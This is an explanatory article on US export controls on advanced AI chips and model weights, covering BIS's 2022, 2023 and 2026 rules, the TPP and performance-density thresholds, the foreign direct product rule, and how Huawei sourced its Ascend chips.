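# US export controls on AI chips and models, and the agreements that place American AI data centres in partner countries

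## How US export controls reach a chip, a data centre and an AI model

Under United States export controls on artificial intelligence (AI), the government decides who abroad may receive the most powerful AI chips, the machines that make them and, in some versions of the rules, the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. The controls on AI chips date from October 2022 and mainly target China. BIS has tightened, loosened and rewritten them many times since, most recently in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The government has also made agreements that let partner countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, equip data centres with American chips, subject to security conditions.

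### What officials say the controls are for

Military use comes first in most official texts. In 2024 BIS described its chip rules as a way to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The text of the November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has a longer list of dangers: weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-attacks, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. (US documents of late 2026 write "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones wrote AI, under an executive order that changed the term.)

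China's policy makes it hard to separate military buyers from civilian ones. Under what Beijing calls military-civil fusion, the state seeks to use commercial advances in chips and AI for military purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report for members of Congress, gives that policy as one reason for the controls. It also describes a wider aim since 2018 to keep the American lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's development of rival capabilities. That aim would justify withholding chips even from a Chinese company with no military customers.

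US officials also want to export American AI technology. In its press release on the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) said it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise promoted exports of American hardware, models, software and standards to countries that join an American "AI alliance".

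The arguments for selling and withholding chips conflict most sharply over China. Some parties cited by the Congressional Research Service want fewer chip controls, so that Chinese firms keep depending on American suppliers. Others respond that such sales would fill gaps in China's own production. The first group worries that controls push China to build its own industry. But Beijing set its goal of a world-leading chip industry by 2030 in a 2014 plan, four years before Washington began tightening controls. The controls therefore did not create the ambition, though they may have sped up China's efforts.

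### Why governments control computing power

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, chips repeatedly run text or images through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, so BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which accounts for how many of these operations it can perform each second and at what precision. A large training run uses thousands of chips together, so they must also exchange results quickly. Answering a question with a finished model takes far less computation than training it, but that computation is repeated for every question. Both training and running a model depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory beside the processor that supplies numbers fast enough to keep it busy.

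Demand for this hardware has grown very fast. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation used for leading models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years.

A government that wants to limit a rival's AI can control chips more easily than training data, algorithms or finished models, because chips are physical objects and the others are information that is easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) builds on this difference to make the case for controlling chips. A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can also refuse to supply chips, anyone can count chips and add up their computing power, and very few firms can make them.

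These properties are less reliable than the argument suggests. Electricity use can reveal a big computing site, but Ansari points out that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and engineers can package several older chips together to approach the performance of a newer one. Ansari also regards the concentration of chipmaking as temporary, and the opportunity it offers as already shrinking.

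Production of advanced AI chips is currently concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the chips at the centre of the rules but own no factories, so they send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which etches the circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print with light of a very short wavelength and are sold only by ASML of the Netherlands. American firms such as Applied Materials supply other machines in the same factories, for laying down and etching away thin layers of material. Cadence, also American, is one of a few suppliers of chip-design software. The Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Other plants then join the processor to its memory, test the result and build it into a server. US controls therefore have to apply to foreign companies as well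 as American ones to have much effect.

### The law and its three kinds of control

Congress gave BIS its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS uses them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Each item on its control list has a classification number (ECCN), such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. An item can require a licence because of where it is going, what it will be used for or who will receive it, and all three reasons can apply to one shipment.

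Controls by destination depend on BIS's country groups. Before November 2026, advanced chips generally needed a licence for shipment to groups D:1 (countries of national-security concern), D:4 (countries of missile-technology concern) and D:5 (arms-embargoed countries). Group D:5 has 22 members, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives "regional stability" as the legal ground for these licences. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users or countries. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among entities that the US has approved in advance.

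End-use controls depend on what the recipient plans to do with the item. A chip that can normally be exported to a country without a licence may need one if it will go into a Chinese supercomputer. The November 2026 rule extended this approach to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau.

End-user controls depend on who receives the item. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive specified items without a licence. Because the list works by name, a business can escape these controls if a listed company sells it. In November 2020, Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, sold its phone business Honor to a consortium backed by Chinese government bodies. BIS never listed Honor, so Honor could buy American technology again. BIS tried to close such gaps in September 2025 by extending end-user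 controls to affiliates of certain listed organisations, but suspended the change six weeks later. The suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 unless BIS extends it (BIS, 2025).

BIS also restricts exports of advanced AI chips to companies it has not named. Since 17 November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send these chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The company's own location makes no difference, so the rule covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS restated this rule on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

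The effect of a licence requirement depends on the policy BIS uses to review applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application on its facts. BIS can therefore change trade a great deal without changing the list of controlled chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. BIS can also exempt whole classes of shipment, approve a recipient in advance as a "validated end-user", or write to a single company to tell it that a product now needs a licence. In 2025 it told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing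 rare-earth magnets for American firms.

Many of the controls apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden destination, use or user. The legal definition includes awareness that one of these is highly probable, so a seller cannot safely ignore warning signs. Even so, the Congressional Research Service sees the standard as limiting companies' liability for what happens to their exports.

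### Goods that never touch the United States

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover American-made items anywhere in the world, and items of any origin while they are in the United States. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and most of those sold abroad never enter the United States. US law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

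The rule has two parts. The first concerns how the product was made, and a product can meet it in two ways. Either it is the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is already subject to the EAR, or it comes from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment is itself the direct product of listed American technology or software. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate result of using the technology, and counts testing machines as essential equipment. A machine built outside the United States from American technology can be enough to bring the plant's output under US law. For advanced chips, the product must also carry one of the listed classifications, chiefly 3A090 or 4A090.

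The second part concerns where the product goes. Under the November 2024 version of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made AI chip came under US law if the seller knew that it was bound for a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, with some exceptions, or for a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. A January 2025 rule made the scope worldwide, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the January rule, which left companies unsure which parts survived. The November 2026 rule repealed most of it but kept the worldwide scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An advanced chip from a plant that meets the first part is now subject to the EAR wherever it goes,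 but the three kinds of control determine whether a given sale needs a licence.

BIS had several versions of this rule before it applied one to AI chips. In 2020 it used an expanded version to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei with American tools. In February 2022 it gathered the versions into one section of the EAR (Federal Register, 2022), and in December 2024 it added more versions for chipmaking equipment.

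### One server's route

Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner orders a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

Nvidia's engineers in California send the chip design to TSMC. The design is controlled technology, and sending it abroad is an export, but sending it to Taiwan does not require a licence. TSMC then makes the chips with American machines and software, and the foreign direct product rule brings them under the EAR while they are still in the factory. A foundry also needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips if BIS's rules do not recognise their designer as approved or authorised. This requirement is mainly meant to stop a Chinese company from having its own AI chip made in Taiwan, and it barely affects Nvidia's orders.

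A contract manufacturer in Taiwan builds the chips into a server, which is then classified as a 4A090 computer. Shipping it to Malaysia is a re-export, the movement of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Until 18 November 2026, the shipment would not have needed a licence because of its destination alone. Now it does, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files reports. A shipment to Germany would still not need a licence because of its destination alone.

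The seller must then check the buyer as well as the country. A Chinese parent company would trigger the end-user control whether the buyer was in Malaysia or Germany. A data centre's customers would trigger the end-use control if it gave companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts that at about 95 such servers. The seller has to ask the data centre's operator how it checks its customers. If the operator will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use.

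US export controls still apply to the server after delivery. If the Malaysian company sells it to another company in Malaysia, the sale is an in-country transfer (a change of user or use within one foreign country) and may need its own licence. Sending the server on to China would be another re-export. Since November 2026, even if the server never moves, the data centre's owner or operator must get a licence if the centre later starts renting enough computing power to Chinese companies. A seller that ships without a licence must warn the buyer of this requirement, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS's power to regulate such renting is disputed, because it had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because no one has exported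 their chips.

BIS therefore has legal authority over the server at every stage, but no way to monitor it. Ansari observes that the controls depend on someone being able to verify a chip's use after sale, detect its diversion through third countries and notice when a restricted company rents it, but do not provide any of these abilities.

### From the chip to the model

AI models are harder to control than servers because their weights are a file that can be copied and sent electronically. In January 2025 BIS created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models whose developers keep them private, and added a foreign direct product rule to cover such weights produced abroad. It never enforced either, and the November 2026 rule deleted both. The EAR now restricts the models that Chinese developers train mainly through the chip controls, because a developer must buy or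 rent the hardware and the supplier may need a licence in either case.

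## The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS released its first general controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and the chip limits took effect two weeks later. Earlier US policy had relied mostly on naming dangerous buyers, but the new rule required a licence to send any chip above a certain performance level to anyone in China. A year later BIS rewrote the limits because Nvidia had released chips that fell just outside them and were nearly as good for training AI models.

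### From named buyers to a whole country

BIS's 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations that BIS had put on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021. Under the older approach, BIS listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed China used for work on nuclear explosives. It listed five more in 2019 for their military ties and their part in exascale computing (machines that perform a billion billion calculations a second), and another seven in April 2021 for supporting the Chinese military or its weapons programmes.

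Export controls on military buyers and uses work if the US government can identify the buyers, or if the seller knows what a buyer plans to do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged that China's policy of military-civil fusion had made both harder. A licence requirement for all of China avoids this problem because the seller needs to know only the chip's performance and destination. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

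The US government also decided that it wanted a larger lead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had long used a "sliding scale" that kept it a couple of generations ahead, and that it now needed "as large a lead as possible". When a company quoted these remarks as a criticism, BIS replied in its next rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that its controls were consistent with Sullivan's policy. Under a sliding scale, officials raise the limit as chips improve, so the rival always gets last generation's product, whereas under a fixed limit the gap grows with each new generation.

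BIS gave military and human-rights reasons for the 2022 rule. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to improve radar, jamming and signals intelligence, and to do calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It said China was also using AI to track and monitor its citizens. The rule therefore covered exports for Chinese supercomputers as well as individual chips, applied the foreign direct product rule to AI chips for the first time, and restricted the machines that make advanced chips.

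### Two limits, and chips designed to miss one of them

Under the 2022 version of classification 3A090, a chip needed a licence for China only if it exceeded two limits at once.

One limit was on computing power, which BIS measured by multiplying the number of operations a chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The limit was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations. Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that use short, less precise numbers on the same scale as chips that use longer ones.

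The other limit concerned how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS set it at 600 gigabytes a second in total across all the chip's connections except those to its working memory. A chip with slow links is less useful in large training runs, where thousands of chips work together.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was just over the computing limit, and its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes a second. The newer H100 was far over both limits. Nvidia then made the A800 and the H800 for Chinese customers, cutting the links to 400 gigabytes a second in both. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes them as basically identical to the A100 and H100 except for slower connections and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit precision, but AI training mostly does not, so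 the H800 kept nearly everything an AI developer wanted.

Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 without a licence because they exceeded only one of the two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both. Their slower links were a disadvantage, but engineers can reduce it by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly did with a few thousand H800s. By October 2023, BIS had concluded that some chips its rules did not restrict offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those they did.

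### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS answered with a rule released on 17 October 2023 that took effect a month later. The National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023) reported that BIS had removed the limit on connection speed, so slowing a chip's links no longer made it exportable. In one reply to a commenter, BIS wrote that it was keeping the limit, but the new legal text of 3A090 does not contain it.

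BIS also defined computing power more carefully. Companies had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", and BIS agreed. It now bases the count on the multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Total processing performance (TPP) is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

added up over all the processing units on the chip. The 2 follows the industry's habit of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the first two terms together usually match the speed on a chip's data sheet. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS uses the speed for ordinary matrices and ignores the higher figures that makers advertise for sparse ones, in which many of the numbers are zero.

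Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. BIS added it so that buyers could not get around the TPP limit by using a larger number of smaller data-centre chips. Only silicon made with non-planar transistors, the raised, three-dimensional kind used in modern manufacturing, counts towards the area. A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's density by attaching a large piece of cheap silicon made with an older process.

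The 2023 rule used these two measures to create a stricter and a looser category:

| Classification | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip belongs to a category if it fits either of that category's rows. Data-centre chips in 3A090.a need a licence. For data-centre chips in 3A090.b, BIS created an exception that lets an exporter to China notify BIS, which then has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead or needs a licence. The exception does not cover sales to military users. In *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access* (2024), BIS added that computers containing such chips also require notification. Chips that their makers neither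 design nor market for data centres fall outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives certain high-end gaming chips as an example. Chips of this kind with a TPP of 4,800 or more qualify for the notification procedure.

If a designer split an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, but 3A090.a would still cover them because their performance density would be the same as the H100's. If the designer split it into ten, each chip would have a TPP of about 1,580, and 3A090 would not cover them because its lowest TPP threshold is 1,600. A buyer could in principle assemble the same computing power from these smaller chips, but would need ten times as many and far more equipment to connect them.

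### Five Nvidia chips under the two rules

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, and dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 19.4. Both are more than three times their limits. The H800 has the same figures, and its slower links no longer exempt it from the controls.

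The A100 performs 312 trillion such operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, 4% over the limit. Dividing the TPP by the chip's area of 826 square millimetres gives a density of about 6.04, 2% over the density limit. Both limits for 3A090.a are therefore just below the figures for a chip that Nvidia released in 2020. The A800 has the same TPP and density, so BIS's 2023 rule covers it too.

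Nvidia introduced the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368. A chip of its density falls under 3A090.b at a TPP of 2,400, about 1.4% higher. The H20's silicon is as large as the H100's, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would also have put it in 3A090.b. It therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification under these limits, though the government imposed a separate licence requirement on it in 2025.

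| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not covered | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | Not covered | 3A090.a |
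| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the rule, the H20, but this time it had to give up most of the computing power. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP on the same area of expensive silicon. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the new measures take no account of the size and speed of a chip's memory. A chip can therefore have a low TPP and still be useful for running a finished model.

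### Forty-three countries instead of one

BIS also wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries. It cited credible public reports that they were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China that contained them. It therefore extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those that also appear on its lists of close partners. Mondaq counted 43 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

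Buyers in most of these countries could still get chips under the new licence requirement. BIS reviewed applications for countries outside group D:5 under a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese company's Saudi subsidiary could therefore expect a refusal, even though a Saudi telecoms company could expect to get its chips after a wait.

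Renting was harder to control, because a Chinese company that rents chips in a foreign data centre never receives them. In October 2023, BIS asked cloud companies to comment on possible further rules, including a requirement to check their customers' identities.

### The case for denying a rival computing power

Supporters of the chip limits point to how AI models have improved. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu found that performance rises predictably as a model and its training data grow, and researchers at OpenAI extended the finding to the computing power used in training. Later work, known as Chinchilla, showed how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training data. If these relationships hold, a developer with much more computing power can expect to build a better model, and a rival with less needs some other advantage to catch up.

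Ben Buchanan treated AI as a source of national power that depends on data, algorithms and computing power. He argued that computing power gave the United States its most durable advantage, because few places make advanced chips and governments can control their export. He considered data overrated as a strategic resource. On this view, the chip limits leave Chinese laboratories and military planners with less computing power for all their projects, including those unknown to American intelligence, and do not have to stop any particular weapon.

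Some companies asked for more notice before such rules take effect, and BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers. Once in force, the limits become more severe as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years. By 2025 the most powerful of them, the B300, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. That ratio reflects the gap facing Chinese buyers only if the controls work and no company outside their reach sells a comparable chip.

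BIS accepted that the policy has drawbacks. Commenters told it that sales in China help pay for American research, that China might retaliate, and that the 2022 rule had already given Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials a significant boost. BIS acknowledged that Chinese companies might fill the gaps created by the controls, and said that it had aimed them at "key gateway items" that China did not make itself. It also said that the best policy combines restrictions on China with support for the American chip industry, for which Congress had appropriated more than $52 billion.

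### Does computing power measure danger?

The main objection is that these limits measure the wrong thing. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, accept that computing power is a bottleneck for building the largest language models, but deny that it shows how dangerous an AI system is. Ukraine's military uses AI models with a few million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These military models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer with roughly a fourteenth of the power of the H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100. Gupta and Reddie also describe *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. An export limit on data-centre chips does little to prevent models of this kind, which can be dangerous without being large.

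One commenter on the 2022 rule had similarly told BIS that most Chinese military systems use older chips that China can make itself. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons, but said that advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that China uses to design nuclear and other advanced weapons. This reply supports the rule as a limit on supercomputing and the most advanced weapons, but it does not address the Ukrainian example.

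A better defence of the limits is that BIS has to decide about a chip before it is shipped, when the model it will train does not yet exist. Gupta and Reddie would rather regulators judged AI systems by their intended use and demonstrated abilities, with regularly updated tests of dangerous skills. That could work for a developer who lets American evaluators examine a model, but a Chinese laboratory has no obligation to do so and is least likely to submit its most worrying models. Gupta and Reddie themselves write that intent and use are hard to measure and even harder to govern.

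Chip limits cannot keep China from using AI in war, because small models are enough for many military tasks. But this does not refute the narrower claim that the limits make very large training runs and supercomputers slower and more expensive for China.

Gupta and Reddie also argue that because the government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, officials can move a limit whenever commercial interests change. They cite the Trump administration's December 2025 decision to allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200's TPP is far above the limit that BIS had defended two years earlier as necessary for national security. But a clearer definition might not have prevented the decision. An administration that wanted the sales could also have overridden a test of dangerous capabilities, or argued that the buyers would pass it.

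Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the gap in computing power will last. They expect controls to make chips harder and more expensive to obtain in the short term, while giving the restricted country a strong reason to develop its own. Britain tried during the first industrial revolution to keep its textile machines and know-how from reaching other countries, but rival industries in the United States and continental Europe got them anyway. The textile comparison is little help in estimating how long a country would take to develop its own AI chips, which for China depends largely on whether it can get the machines to make them.

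## Controls on chipmaking, and how many AI chips China makes itself

Limiting chip sales achieves little if the buyer can make equivalent chips at home, so the United States also restricts Chinese companies' access to chipmaking machines, expert help, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and foreign foundries, which make chips designed by other firms. These controls have kept Chinese output far below Nvidia's, but Huawei got around several of them for long enough to build more than a million AI chips, largely from foreign parts.

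### Machines and expert help

BIS began with three measures in October 2022, described in Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022). It put certain chipmaking tools on the control list. It required a licence to send any item under the EAR, however ordinary, to a Chinese plant making advanced chips. It also barred American citizens and companies from supporting such a plant without a licence, even if nothing they supplied fell under the EAR. The last measure matters because chipmaking machines need constant adjustment and repair, often by the maker's own engineers.

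BIS has since revised its definition of an advanced chip. The December 2024 version (Holland & Knight, 2024) covers logic chips (processors) that have non-planar transistors or are of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer. It also covers NAND flash memory with at least 128 layers, and DRAM, the working memory from which HBM is built, above a certain density.

Lithography is the hardest step to replace. No plant in China can buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, including those owned by Samsung and TSMC. Chinese factories print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength about fourteen times as long. They can still make fine patterns by multi-patterning, or printing a layer in several passes that each add some of the lines. Each extra pass takes machine time, must line up almost perfectly with the one before and adds another chance of a defect. SMIC, China's leading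 foundry, uses multi-patterning to make 7-nanometre-class chips.

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own plants in China, and the Biden administration let them import American tools freely. The Trump administration called this a loophole and ended it. The Commerce Department intended to license enough equipment to keep the plants running but not to expand or upgrade them (Liu, 2025, *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*). The two Korean firms' Chinese plants make about 15% of the world's NAND and 10% of its DRAM, so a stoppage would have hurt buyers everywhere. All three companies received annual licences for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews.

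### Dutch and Japanese rules

American controls on chipmaking tools work only if ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan also don't sell China the tools that the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research are barred from selling. The US government has usually left the Dutch and Japanese governments to regulate their own companies, while trying to align the three countries' rules. BIS added tools to its controls in October 2023, apparently to match recent Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In September 2024 BIS issued more controls on advanced technologies, which the rule's title described as consistent with those of "international partners".

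The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have rarely imposed controls at the same time. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that matching Dutch and Japanese controls often come six months after the American ones, or never. Chinese factories use the delay to order years' worth of machines. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan controls re-exports as the United States does, so a restricted tool can still reach China through a third country. The three governments' rules also don't cover every supplier of critical parts. For example, the vacuum-valve maker VAT is based in Switzerland, which had no such controls.

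BIS also decides many tool licences by which chips a factory makes, although some machines can make both old and new kinds. ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine, can produce 7-nanometre-class chips, yet ASML could still sell it to some SMIC plants in 2025. Patel and colleagues favour stricter controls, but these examples also count against the controls, since they show American firms losing sales while China still gets the machines.

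### The December 2024 rule

BIS tried to close some of these gaps on 2 December 2024 with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which added two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. These can bring a foreign machine under US law if American technology went into making it, or if it contains a chip that required such technology to make. The second test applies very widely because modern machines contain many chips, and American equipment helped to make most of them.

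One of the two rules applies to organisations that BIS marks with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* reports 140 additions to the list that day and 16 organisations with the new mark. A foreign supplier needs a licence if it knows that a marked organisation is a party to the sale, or that the item will go into equipment the organisation makes or orders. But according to Patel and colleagues, Washington routinely exempts Dutch and Japanese firms, the most important suppliers, from its equipment controls.

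The December rule also created classification 3A090.c for HBM. The three companies that dominate HBM production, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, all depend on American technology. BIS gave companies until 31 December to comply, and Chinese buyers used the time to stockpile. BIS had refused to delay its 2022 chip rule because it expected them to do this. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China that month. They put China's total stock at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each. News of the planned controls had circulated for months, so a shorter deadline would have prevented only part of the stockpiling.

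In September 2025, BIS had still not put CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker and its best hope of making HBM, on the Entity List. Patel and colleagues reported that the company had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be listed.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC may not make AI chips for it. Another Chinese company, Sophgo, ordered chips from TSMC that went to Huawei. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the 7-nanometre wafers Huawei obtained this way in 2024 were worth about $500 million. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Huawei's 910C chip contains two dies, and the older 910B contains one.

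In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued that January, explained why this had not been enough. Some chips with fewer transistors exceed the 3A090 limits. A customer can also order a die just under the warning level and have another company package it into something more powerful. A foundry often cannot check, because its contract may forbid it to study the customer's design file. BIS wrote that the danger of a designer misstating a chip's abilities "is not hypothetical".

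BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that a logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer is a restricted data-centre chip if it also meets BIS's transistor-count criteria. An "approved" or "authorized" designer can overcome this presumption by attesting that the chip is below the limits. (BIS approves designers individually and lists them, while authorised designers qualify by meeting set criteria.) ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that an approved packaging company, or a foundry that packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries, can also overcome it by attesting that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Both kinds of evidence depend on facts that a manufacturer can verify, unlike the designer's own description of the chip.

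BIS also added 16 organisations to the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore, and required extra checks and reports on authorised designers.

The November 2026 rule closed the transistor-count route to designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of five countries the rule singled out, such as Malaysia. These designers generally have to be approved or authorised. BIS also began to require a licence for a foundry to hand over a restricted data-centre chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 and A:5, which include American partners, can count as authorised. Holland & Knight points out that this excludes Israel, where designers now need individual approval from BIS. Under a BIS rule of April 2026, designers must apply for approval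 by 31 December 2026, after which applicants may count as authorised for 180 days.

The change seems to have slowed legitimate trade immediately. TSMC paused some shipments to Chinese and other designers to check compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). TSMC has not confirmed this. An unnamed source told Nikkei that the rule also affected phone and car chips, which is plausible because the 16-nanometre generation is about ten years old and common in consumer goods.

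### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

No public figure for Huawei's output is official. Patel and colleagues base theirs on estimates of how many dies Huawei had from TSMC and SMIC and how much HBM it had to go with them. They estimate that Huawei produced 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs.

On these figures, the chips made in 2024 and 2025 contain at most 2.5 million dies in total. TSMC's 2.9 million dies would have covered all of them, before packaging losses, although Huawei also used some dies from SMIC. Output in those years is therefore poor evidence of what China can make by itself.

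For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips by working out how many each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

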